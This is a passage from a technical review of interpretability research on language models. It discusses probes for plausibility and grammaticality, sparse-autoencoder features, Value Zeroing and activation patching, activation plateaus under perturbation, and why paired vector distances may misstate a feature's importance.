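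The choice of nouns could also help the probe. Each profession has a fixed set of expected and implausible objects, so bakers bake bread or sunlight, and painters create murals or gravity. Many of the implausible objects are abstract or intangible, and a probe could learn to recognize that kind of noun without any information about the profession. The probe's failure in the early layers shows that the average doesn't simply reveal which word is present, but later layers may represent a noun's general category more strongly. Reusing the nouns so that each is plausible in one sentence and implausible in another would rule out this explanation.

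The researchers also estimated how many dimensions the representations effectively occupy, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The λ values are the variances along the main directions of the data. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. Implausible sentences had a slightly higher ratio in layers 1 to 6, by at most 1.9, and a lower one after layer 12. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suggest that the model first explores more possibilities and then settles on an interpretation. But the words before the final noun are the same in both conditions, so the early difference must come from the nouns. The implausible nouns may simply be a more varied group.

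Probes can also rely on word order. In *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), probes for plausibility did better in later layers but only partly generalized to other types of sentence. In early layers, some scored below chance on a surface form they weren't trained on. Word order could explain the below-chance scores. In the active voice, "The teacher bought the laptop" is plausible and "The laptop bought the teacher" is not, so a probe may learn that plausible sentences begin with a person. That rule gives the wrong answer in the passive voice, where the plausible sentence is "The laptop was bought by the teacher".

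Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used a design that avoids some of these problems. Their sentences fall into four categories: probable (e.g. chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). For each pair of categories, they averaged the difference vectors between matching sentences. They then classified new pairs by checking which sentence's vector extended further in the average direction.

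Every vector came from the final full stop, which is the same token in both sentences, so its embedding contains no information about which word was replaced. The directions were also tested on other datasets. Some of these were deliberately misleading, pairing a nonsensical sentence whose words are related, such as one in which a microscope funds research, with one that is merely unlikely, such as one in which a traveler funds it.

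In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the average directions distinguished every pair of categories at least as well as the probability of the sentence did. They also came closer to people's judgments. For example, 5% of people thought it possible to clean a cloud. Gemma-2-9B's directions predicted 9%, while its sentence probabilities predicted 57%.

In Lepori and colleagues' models, inconceivable sentences became distinguishable from the others in the earliest layers, and improbable sentences became distinguishable from impossible ones last. This resembles the order that Li and colleagues found in RoBERTa, where cruder errors were also detectable in earlier layers. But Lepori and colleagues could separate probable from improbable events, while unlikely situations had no detectable effect on RoBERTa's surprisal. The results may differ partly because Lepori and colleagues used a direction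 instead of a distance, although their models were also much larger.

### A direction for grammaticality

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, applied nearly the same method to grammar. They used a mass-mean probe, which has no weights to train. It takes the average vector of the grammatical sentences, μ¹, and subtracts that of the ungrammatical ones, μ⁰:

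θ = μ¹ − μ⁰

For a new sentence with the vector x, the probe's estimate of the probability that it is grammatical is

g(x) = σ(θᵀx)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and turns zero into 0.5. The researchers first subtract an average from the vectors so that zero is a sensible boundary.

If the grammatical vector in the earlier example is (10, 0) and the ungrammatical one is (10, 1), centering them gives (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), so θ is (0, −1). The grammatical sentence gets σ(0.5), or about 0.62, and the ungrammatical one gets about 0.38.

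If the data consist of complete pairs, θ is exactly the average difference vector, pointing from ungrammatical to grammatical. The average paired distance uses the same difference vectors but averages only their sizes, so movements in opposite directions don't cancel out as they do in the probe.

Li and Kim tested 25 left-to-right models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, using vectors from the last layer. They calculated θ from example sentences in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on the 67 datasets in BLiMP, which each cover one grammatical contrast. They counted a probe as successful on a dataset if it was significantly more accurate than probes with shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points.

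The smallest model, Pythia-14m, succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4%), and Qwen3-14B succeeded on 63 (94.0%). A probe could succeed without being very accurate, however. In five of the strongest models, successful probes judged single English sentences correctly only about 67% of the time. The probes were more accurate at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. On that task, they ranged from 13.4 points worse than sentence probability to 6.9 points better, with the larger models doing best.

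The researchers also looked for the point in the sentence where the signal appears. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error becomes clear at "likes". Probes succeeded at the word with the error and at the final punctuation mark, but not at the word just before the error.

The probes' failure just before the error is less informative than it seems. "These dogs" begins both the correct and the incorrect sentence, and a left-to-right model gives "dogs" the same vector in both, so no probe could tell the sentences apart at that word. The check is useful only for pairs whose wording differs before that point. The researchers chose the 5-point threshold after seeing how much the probes' results varied at this position. That variation was small, between −2.6 and +1.7 points, which is better evidence than the lack of successes.

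The results at the final punctuation mark are easier to interpret because the token there is normally the same in both sentences. Probes succeeded more often at this position than at the error, but when they succeeded at the error, they were more accurate than at the punctuation mark.

### Grammar, probability and plausibility

Ungrammatical sentences are usually less probable than grammatical ones, so a probe might detect improbable text instead of bad grammar. To test this, Li and Kim calculated θ from the most probable fifth of the ungrammatical sentences and the least probable fifth of the grammatical ones. A probe that had learned only probability from these examples would treat probable sentences as ungrammatical and fail on normal test data. But the largest drop in any model's average accuracy was 3.2 points.

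The plausibility test used sentences that come in a sensible and a nonsensical version, each with grammatical and ungrammatical forms. Probes trained on the sensible sentences were only 1.1 points less accurate on the nonsensical ones. If the probes responded to any kind of oddity, they should have often misclassified grammatical nonsense as ungrammatical.

There was some overlap, though. About 11% of grammar probes also worked on datasets about other properties, such as whether an event is plausible or easy to imagine. To find out whether this overlap explained the results, the researchers calculated a direction φ for the other properties and removed it from θ:

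θ_new = θ − (θ · φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

If θ is (3, 1) and φ is (1, 0), removing the part of θ that lies along φ leaves (0, 1). The probes worked about as well after this change. They stopped working when φ was instead an average of other grammar directions, so the method can remove a shared signal.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with much cruder training data. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighboring tokens. A language model judged about 94% of a sample of the damaged sentences to be ungrammatical. The researchers trained linear probes on the last token's vector in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and probes on the middle layers generally worked best.

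The probes were then tested on subtler errors that linguists had collected or constructed. In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", for example, the verb should agree with "key". On three English benchmarks, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did. On pairs that differed only in plausibility, the probes did worse than the probabilities, which is the desired result for a probe meant to detect grammar.

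The English probes also worked in other languages. The table shows the AUC for Gemma-2-9B.

| Language | Sentence probability | English-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

In choosing between two versions of a sentence, the probe did better than probability on Chinese pairs, at 75% correct to 62%. On Dutch pairs, probability was slightly ahead, at 86% to 84%.

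The probe scores were only weakly to moderately correlated with sentence probability, with rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP. However, another linear probe could explain 51% to 68% of the variation in probability from the same kind of vectors, taken at the last token. The grammar probes could have relied on that information, but they evidently learned something else as well.

These experiments are good evidence that larger models encode grammaticality separately from probability and plausibility, but they don't show that paired distance measures grammaticality. Inserting a random word and choosing the wrong verb form probably move the vectors by very different amounts, but a probe trained on one error can detect the other if both move the vectors partly in the same direction.

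### Is there one signal for all errors?

If a model has a general representation of errors, a probe trained on one kind of error should detect other kinds. Wu and Ettinger (2021), in *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings*, tested this with four changes, including "a scarf yellow" for "a yellow scarf" and "a man ride" for "a man rides". Probes on older recurrent networks could often detect the change they were trained on, but usually fell to about chance on the others. Probes on BERT and RoBERTa did better than chance on the changes they weren't trained on, though not as well as probes trained on those changes.

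The probes' mistakes on 10,000 normal sentences suggest a mixture of general and specific signals. For BERT, 28.6% of the sentences wrongly flagged by at least one of the three word-order probes were flagged by two or more. Several of the sentences that all three flagged were fragments or had a convoluted structure. But the probe for verb agreement had partly learned a quirk of its training data, in which past-tense verbs were uncommon. It flagged 32% of all the normal sentences, mostly because of such verbs.

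Li and Kim tested the idea on a larger scale, training probes on 40 datasets and testing each probe on all 40. Excluding tests on the same phenomenon lowered the success rate at the final token by only about 2 points on average, which is strong evidence that part of the signal is shared across phenomena. Accuracy was still 6.6 points higher when training and testing covered the same phenomenon, and 14 points higher at the word with the error, so part of the signal is specific to each phenomenon.

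Results from studies of individual components are less unified. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues compared the activations of single units (dimensions of the residual stream) in seven models. For each of BLiMP's 67 phenomena, they selected the 1% of units whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on the phenomenon by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units.

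No unit was in the selected 1% for all 67 phenomena. The most widely shared unit, in a Gemma model, was selected for 52. Different types of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, shared about 15% to 23% of their units with each other, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena.

As a baseline, Kryvosheieva and colleagues also replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with other words of similar length and frequency, keeping the sentences grammatical. The units that responded most to these replacements had a 13% overlap with the agreement units. This is slightly lower than the overlap between types of agreement, and higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to a change of word in general.

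### Searching for an error detector

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for components that respond to errors and nothing else. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a residual-stream vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Such features often have a clearer meaning than single dimensions. The researchers scored each feature j by how much more active it was in ungrammatical sentences:

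Φⱼ = average of (zⱼ in the ungrammatical sentence − zⱼ in the grammatical one)

Here z is the feature's activation, averaged over tokens and sentence pairs. They then removed the features with the highest scores and measured how the probability of each sentence changed. A real error detector had to meet three criteria at the same layer:

- **Effect on errors:** Removing the features makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, and does so more than removing random features.
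- **Stability:** The probability of grammatical sentences hardly changes.
- **Preference:** After the removal, ungrammatical sentences are on average more probable than grammatical ones, and by more than after removing random features.

The table shows how many of BLiMP's 13 broader categories met each criterion with statistical support in at least one layer.

| Model | Effect on errors | Stability | Preference | All three |
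|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The features clearly affect how the models process ungrammatical sentences, but most of them affect grammatical sentences too. Hardy and Padó conclude that the models contain information about errors, but that it cannot be cleanly separated from more general information about the sentence.

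Their preference criterion is too strict. It is meant to test whether removing the features affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones, but the formula also requires the model to end up preferring the ungrammatical ones. The difference between the changes they report for GPT-2 is a more direct test.

| Category in GPT-2 | Change for ungrammatical sentences | Change for grammatical sentences | Difference |
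|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | +0.26 | +0.23 | +0.03 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | +0.19 | +0.05 | +0.14 |
| Quantifiers | +0.44 | +0.13 | +0.31 |
| Filler–gap dependencies | +0.59 | +0.20 | +0.39 |

The values are changes in log-probability, so +0.26 means a sentence becomes about 30% more probable. For subject–verb agreement, the features have nearly the same effect on correct and incorrect sentences. For determiner–noun agreement ("that stores" instead of "that store"), the effect is about four times as large on incorrect sentences as on correct ones, but the category fails the preference criterion because GPT-2 still assigns higher probability to the correct sentences afterward. The evidence for selective features is therefore somewhat better than it looks from the counts, though few of the features leave the probability of grammatical sentences unchanged.

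### Why the studies disagree

The probes of Li and Kim and Wang and colleagues suggest a general signal, while Hardy and Padó found no feature shared by all categories. Both results can be right, because a direction may combine many components that each carry little information. If an error shifts each of 1,000 independent dimensions by a tenth of its standard deviation, a probe that uses only one of them would be right about 52% of the time, and a search for individual detectors would find nothing notable. A probe that adds up all 1,000 would be right about 94% of the time.

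The signal is probably more concentrated than that. Wang and colleagues found that probes restricted to 0.01% of a model's units, about ten in some cases, still worked well on BLiMP. Probes on randomly chosen units did less well but still beat guessing, so the information appears to be widespread but uneven. The selected units may not be dedicated to errors, because a probe only needs them to differ between the two classes in its data. The stability criterion requires that removing them leave the model's processing of grammatical sentences unaffected.

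The studies also use different standards of generality. Li and Kim count a transfer as successful if accuracy beats the shuffled-label baseline by 5 points, and an average of 56% of dataset combinations met that standard at the final token across all their models. Hardy and Padó require three causal effects at once. The results fit a partly shared direction that becomes more general in larger models, combined with signals for particular kinds of error, but give little support to a single component that switches on whenever a sentence is ungrammatical. A more direct comparison would remove the direction θ, rather than individual features, from a running model and check whether ungrammatical sentences become more probable while grammatical ones stay the same.

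## Changing activations directly: does a larger distance mean a larger effect?

Comparing a word's vectors in two sentences cannot show whether the rest of the model uses the difference between them. Researchers can test this by changing a vector inside a running model (an activation) and measuring the effect on later layers or the output. In such experiments, the size of the change is a poor predictor of the size of its effect. Many models barely respond to a small change but respond sharply once it passes a threshold, which depends on the change's direction and starting point. In a small network trained to compute two features equally well, the feature with the weaker trace in the vectors was also easier to flip.

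### Removing one word's contribution

When two words trade places, practically every vector in the sentence moves, and the paired distance doesn't show which words caused the movement of which others. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, introduced a method that can, called Value Zeroing. (Hosein Mohebbi also led the study of swapped words in BERT.) The method leaves the sentence alone and removes what one token contributes to another in a single layer:

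1. Run the sentence through the model and save the output vector of a target token i at the chosen layer.
2. Set the value vector of another token j to zero in all of that layer's attention heads.
3. Recompute the layer's output for token i, including the residual connections, normalization and feed-forward network.
4. Take the cosine distance between the new output and the saved one.

The distance is token j's score for token i. Repeating the procedure for every pair of tokens gives a square map for each layer. The attention-norm maps for swapped words are similar, but they cover only the computation before the feed-forward network.

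Value Zeroing leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same too. Suppose a verb's attention weights are 0.6 for "pictures", 0.3 for "of" and 0.1 for "hat". Deleting "pictures" from the input would raise the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, even if nothing else changed. The verb's vector would then move partly because "of" and "hat" contribute two and a half times as much. Value Zeroing keeps their weights at 0.3 and 0.1, so it removes only the contribution of "pictures".

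Zeroing a vector is not a neutral change, however. If the value vectors share a large common component, as they may well do in an anisotropic model, zeroing one also removes some of that component and gives the rest of the layer an input unlike any it received in training. The score also covers only one layer. By layer 8, the vector for "hat" contains some information about "pictures", so zeroing "hat" removes some of that too.

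Even so, the method could help explain why the vector for "and" moved when the clauses "the glass broke" and "i cut myself" changed places. If the vector depends mainly on the words right beside "and" in both versions, it probably moved because those words changed. If it depends mainly on "glass", "broke" and "cut" wherever they appear, it more likely reflects how the two events are related. Neither result would show that BERT represents the swapped order as odd.

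### How well the scores match behavior

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues tested the method on sentences in which one word clearly ought to matter. They took 4,276 sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs, and used half of them for testing. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, they hid "do" and had BERT choose between "do" and "does". The correct choice depends only on "pictures". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, and 99% after fine-tuning on this task.

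Value Zeroing gave the decisive word a larger share of the total score than the other methods, while raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. The table gives Spearman correlations from two further tests on BERT before fine-tuning.

| Method | Correlation with probe results across layers | Correlation with the effect of blanking out a word |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |
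| Attention norms | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Raw attention weights | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.01 |

For the first test, the researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict from the hidden word's vector whether the answer was singular or plural. They measured compression, which is how many times shorter the vectors make the message needed to transmit the labels. A compression of 1 means the message is no shorter, and 2 means it takes half as many bits. They then compared compression at each layer with the decisive word's share of the score.

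This comparison of 12 layers has the same weakness as the one for the swapped words, because probes on this task improve steadily with depth. For example, a gradient-based score that falls with depth had a correlation of −0.96. A better sign is that compression in the fine-tuned model jumps at layers 4 (from 1.52 to 1.72) and 9 (from 2.03 to 2.45), where the decisive word's share is also higher.

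Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues concluded that gradients are unreliable for comparing layers, but their gradients ran back from the model's final prediction. The attribution scores for the swapped words came from a separate probe at each layer, so this conclusion doesn't directly undermine them.

In the second test, the team replaced one input word at a time with a marker for unknown words and measured how much the probability of the correct answer dropped. The correlation between this drop and the word's Value Zeroing score, combined over all layers, was 0.26, or 0.31 after fine-tuning. This was higher than for any other method tested. So a word that moves the target's vector further tends to matter more for the prediction, but the relationship is weak.

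The weak correlation may be partly due to the reference measure, because blanking out a word in the input changes the queries and keys, which Value Zeroing avoids. The two measures can agree well in clear cases. In one example, the fine-tuned model was tested on "were" versus "is" in "The pictures of some hat were scaring Marcus". Blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability of the correct answer, "were", by 0.99, and "pictures" also had the highest Value Zeroing score.

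The researchers got nearly the same scores with Euclidean distance, with a rank-based distance, and after normalizing the vectors to curb dominant dimensions. They suggest that these dimensions matter less when comparing a token with itself than with other tokens. This is somewhat reassuring for paired distances, which also compare a token with itself. But the researchers converted the scores into shares within each sentence and layer, and these shares stay the same if a layer shrinks all its distances by the same factor. The check therefore doesn't show whether a distance at layer 3 is comparable with one at layer 11.

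### Several cues for one pronoun

A Value Zeroing score still measures how far a representation moves, so it cannot show whether the prediction uses what the word contributed. In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) combined Value Zeroing with a method that can. They used Wikipedia biographies, including one of the actor Ron Masak whose second sentence ends with "much of his work is in theater". The model had to predict "his", and the text contains four earlier cues to the person's gender ("Ron", "Masak", "actor" and "He"). The test set had 287 texts for each number of cues from two to six.

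The pronoun's vector depended most on the earliest cues in BERT and on the latest cues in GPT-2. This pattern held when the researchers removed the surname and replaced the first name with "he" or "she", so it comes from the cue's position, not from the use of a name.

For the second method, value patching, they wrote a copy of each text with the gender of every cue reversed and saved the value vectors the model computed for that copy. They then ran the model on the original text, replaced one value vector at a time with its saved counterpart, and measured how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. Unlike a zero vector, the replacement is one that the model produces when it reads a text.

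The two methods mostly agreed. Patching the first cue lowered BERT's confidence the most, while patching a later cue lowered GPT-2's the most. The methods disagreed for GPT-2 on texts with only two cues, a first name and a surname. Patching the first name had the larger effect, although Value Zeroing had given a larger distance for the surname. Amirzadeh and colleagues point out that a surname does not indicate gender. Zeroing removes everything the surname contributes, which may be a lot, while patching mainly changes the gender of the cue. The distance reflects all the information a word adds to a vector, but a prediction may depend on very little of it.

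Both models were small. The tests also covered only texts on which the model chose the right pronoun, so the results may not hold for harder texts. GPT-2 chose the right pronoun on 67% of the texts before fine-tuning and 78% afterward.

### Plateaus and jumps

Researchers can also move a vector gradually, instead of removing a contribution entirely, and see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, did this in an early layer of GPT-2 and found that small movements hardly affected the later layers. They called this an activation plateau.

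Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found the same pattern in the OLMo and Qwen2 models, which have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts and saved the vectors of their last tokens after the first layer, A and B. Then they ran the model on the first prompt but replaced A with a mixture:

A + α(B − A)

This vector is the original at α = 0 and the one from the other prompt at α = 1. The researchers tried 50 values in between and measured how far the last layer's vector moved from its original position.

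With the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output of the smallest Qwen2 model hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly, then stayed nearly constant. With "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first two prompts lie in separate "stable regions", while the other two probably share one. This contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because those models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts.

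Suppose activations A and B are 10 units apart, and we move from A to B. The first 4 units produce 5% of the total change in the output, the next 2 produce 90%, and the last 4 produce 5%. Moving 2 units across the boundary in the middle then has 18 times the effect of moving the first 4 units away from A.

The boundaries develop during training. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, the response of a model with random weights was close to a straight line. The jump became sharper as training went on and was sharper in larger models. The same paired distance may therefore have quite different effects early and late in training.

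The effect of a change also depends on how many layers follow it. In a Qwen2 model with 28 layers, Janiak and colleagues found a smoother curve, though still with a clear jump, when they changed the vector after layer 7 instead of layer 1. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) likewise found that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement. A difference that appears early has more layers in which it can fade than one that first appears near the top.

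This can be true even though Jaca and colleagues found that tiny random disturbances grow rapidly in the first few layers, because such a disturbance can grow many times over and still be small compared with the vectors.

### Direction and starting point

How far a vector can move before the output changes sharply depends on the direction it moves in. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved vectors at layer 1 of GPT-2 in steps of 0.5, either toward another vector the model had produced or toward a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the model's vectors. On average, the output changed fastest at a distance of about 20.6 when moving toward a real vector and about 26.2 when moving toward a random point. The vectors' typical length was about 56.

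The step at which the jump occurred varied widely between cases, with a standard deviation of about 10 steps in both groups. If these values are roughly normally distributed, a movement of 23 steps would have passed the jump in about two thirds of the movements toward real vectors, but in only about a quarter of those toward random points.

The effect of a given distance also depends on the starting point. When Giglemiani and colleagues started from a random point instead of a real vector, the output began to change at a smaller distance. The output thus seems to change unusually little near real vectors. A paired distance connects two real vectors, so there may be a plateau of this kind around each of them.

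There is some doubt about how much direction mattered in these early experiments. Heimersheim and Mendel had also reported that movements toward real vectors affect GPT-2 more, but they added a note to their report conceding that the baseline may largely explain the difference. Lee (2024) explains that the baseline was flawed because its direction involved subtracting the original vector. For example, moving from (1, 0) toward (0, 1) adds to the second number but also takes away from the first. The output may change because the original content is disappearing rather than because of what replaces it.

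A related puzzle was that replacing a vector with a sparse autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction seemed to change GPT-2's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance. Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) compared this effect with an improved baseline, and it no longer looked unusual. Giglemiani and colleagues also obtained their directions by subtracting the starting vector, so the same caution applies to their averages.

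### Rotating by the same angle

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, made a cleaner comparison. They rotated a vector a toward a direction d without changing its length:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖

Here d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a. If a is (10, 0) and d⊥ points along the second axis, a rotation of 30 degrees gives (8.66, 5), which also has length 10. For any direction of d⊥, the cosine distance between the old and new vectors is 1 − cos(α), or 0.134 for 30 degrees, and the component along a shrinks by a factor of cos(α). If two rotations of a by the same angle have different effects, the difference must come from the direction.

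The researchers usually rotated the last token's vector at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the change in the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short prompts. (Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as the one model family that didn't show their pattern, so the result may depend on how one moves the vector.) The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the response passes a set threshold. They abandoned their first attempt, a single threshold for all directions, because some directions never reached it and others did so almost at once. Measured by the change in next-token probabilities, the most responsive direction was up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive one. Two movements with the same cosine distance can therefore have very different effects.

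Their main question was whether the model responds differently to changes along certain directions. Many researchers believe that language models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Each active feature then interferes slightly with the others. A model that computes with such features would have to suppress this interference while still responding to the features. Its output should therefore change less when an activation moves along a mixture of two feature directions than when it moves the same distance along either one.

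To find directions that might be features, they averaged the difference vectors of matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The grammar probes of Li and Kim use the same construction. This gave 33 directions for concepts, natural languages and programming languages. For two perpendicular directions with plateau-breaking angles α₁ and α₂, the researchers modeled the angle α(φ) for a mixture as

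(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

The angle φ sets the proportions of the mixture, with 45 degrees giving an even one. If p is 2, mixing the directions doesn't change how far the activation has to move before the output jumps, but if p is larger, it has to move further.

| Kind of direction | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average differences between matched sentences | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
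| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions found by maximizing the response | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Average differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main directions of variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The fourth row is the most useful control. Its directions are also averages of real difference vectors, but the text pairs share no particular contrast. So p seems to rise because of a consistent difference in meaning.

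The effect is modest. Suppose each of two directions breaks the plateau at 30 degrees. An even mixture of them would also break it at 30 degrees if p were 2, at about 32 degrees if p were 2.42, and at 45 degrees if p were extremely large. Going from 30 to 32 degrees raises the cosine distance from 0.134 to 0.153.

However, the result held across five other models and many variations of the method, with the average p for matched sentences staying between 2.24 and 2.63. When the researchers gradually turned the directions toward random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. In a simulated network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions whose cosine similarity to the true ones was about 0.8. Imprecise directions may therefore make the values for language models too low.

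Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the pattern as error correction but acknowledge other explanations for the plateaus. Training may make models robust to small changes, or the layers may push unusual vectors back toward a curved surface where normal ones lie. A high p is also not enough to identify a feature, since a preliminary search for directions with high p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

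Boundaries between basins matter when people steer a model, which means adding a vector to its activations to change what it writes. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that steering moves activations from one basin to another. When they adjusted the strength of each vector so that the activation crossed the boundary, the model was significantly more likely to produce words in the intended language than when they used a fixed strength.

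The same approach would suit swapped words. A researcher could take the vector for "at" in "She waited at the station" and rotate it toward its counterpart in the ungrammatical version and, separately, by the same angle toward the one in an acceptable variant, so that the cosine distances are equal. If the predictions changed much sooner in the ungrammatical case, later layers would be responding to something specific to the bad word order. People would still need to check the sentences because, as *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) notes of its own experiments, no internal analysis replaces semantic validation of the input pairs.

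### An easy feature and a hard one

Nobody has a full list of the features that matter in a language model, so it is hard to know what a small distance leaves out. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann avoided this problem in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) by training small networks on tasks they had designed.

In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to output two features. The easy one was just the value of a single input. The hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd:

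easy = A
hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

If the four inputs are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the sum is 3, so the hard feature is 1. Changing any one input makes the feature 0, so knowing only three of the four doesn't help predict it. After training, the network got both features right on every new example.

The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only around 5%. Yet the final layer does the same thing for both features, turning the vector into a yes or no.

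The variance a feature explains can be converted into a distance. Suppose a feature is present half the time and its presence shifts the vector by a length D. The vectors then lie D/2 to either side of the average, so the feature contributes a variance of D²/4. If one such feature explains ten times as much variance as another, its shift is √10, or about 3.2, times as long. For small angles, its cosine distance is roughly ten times as large.

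The variance measures only the part of the movement that is the same across inputs. Changing W from 0 to 1 may also move the vector in a way that depends on X, Y and Z, so an individual paired distance could be larger than you would expect from the 5%. But that extra movement goes in different directions for different inputs, and you could not tell from a large distance that the network had computed the hard feature.

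To check that the network uses both features, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference vector for each one and added or subtracted multiples of it. For each feature, they could flip the network's answer on every test example without changing its answer for the other feature. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller change.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the easy feature moves the first number of a vector between −5 and 5, and the hard feature moves the second between −1.6 and 1.6. If the final layer multiplies the second number by about 3, both outputs are equally clear. Flipping the easy answer takes a push of just over 5, while flipping the hard one takes just over 1.6. The distance is measured before the multiplication, so it doesn't reflect how much the final layer amplifies each number.

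### Why the easy feature takes up more space

The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute the hard feature from various combinations of the four inputs, and each combination shows up differently in the activations. The gap disappeared when the network learned the hard feature first and the calculation included every pattern of that feature's inputs.

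Features present in 10% of the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of this difference is arithmetic. If a feature is present in a share p of the examples and moves the vector by a distance D, the resulting variance is p(1 − p)D², which is 0.09D² for the rare feature and 0.25D² for the common one. Variance can therefore underrate rare features, which presumably include errors in most training text. A paired distance does not depend on the feature's frequency in this way.

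The researchers found similar gaps in small transformers. In one experiment, a model had to output several facts about English sentences generated from an artificial grammar. The identity of a noun explained far more of the variance in the activations just before the output than whether the noun was singular or plural, possibly because there are many possible nouns but only two grammatical numbers. If larger models are similar, replacing a noun could move a vector much further than an agreement error does, even when the model handles both equally well.

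A different measure of distance would not necessarily help. When Lampinen and colleagues compared whole networks, cosine distance gave results similar to those from Euclidean distance. Keeping only the directions with the most variance made the problem worse. With only two directions kept, the network's output for the easy feature was still perfect, but its output for the hard feature was at chance until the researchers kept at least four. Giving every direction equal weight can also cause problems, as the 2025 paper points out. A network with two yes-or-no outputs can use only two directions in its last hidden layer, so equal weighting would mostly amplify noise.

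### From small networks to language models

The pattern has exceptions even among small networks. With Adam, a common training method, and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the hard feature had slightly more variance. In one type of image network, shape had the most variance, although the network learned it most slowly. A small distance is therefore not a reliable sign of a difficult feature.

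A larger problem is that Lampinen and colleagues made the features equally important by design. In a language model, a feature may produce a small distance because it is hard to compute, rare, or unimportant. Their experiments show that a feature with a small distance can be important, but not how often this is the case. They also used synthetic data with independent features, and their models had little need to adapt what they represented to the context, which language models do constantly.

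There is some evidence from larger models, but it is mixed. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fel and others of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It also found that networks learn simpler features earlier, but those features tended to matter more for the networks' decisions. In realistic settings, then, the strongly represented features may often be the important ones.

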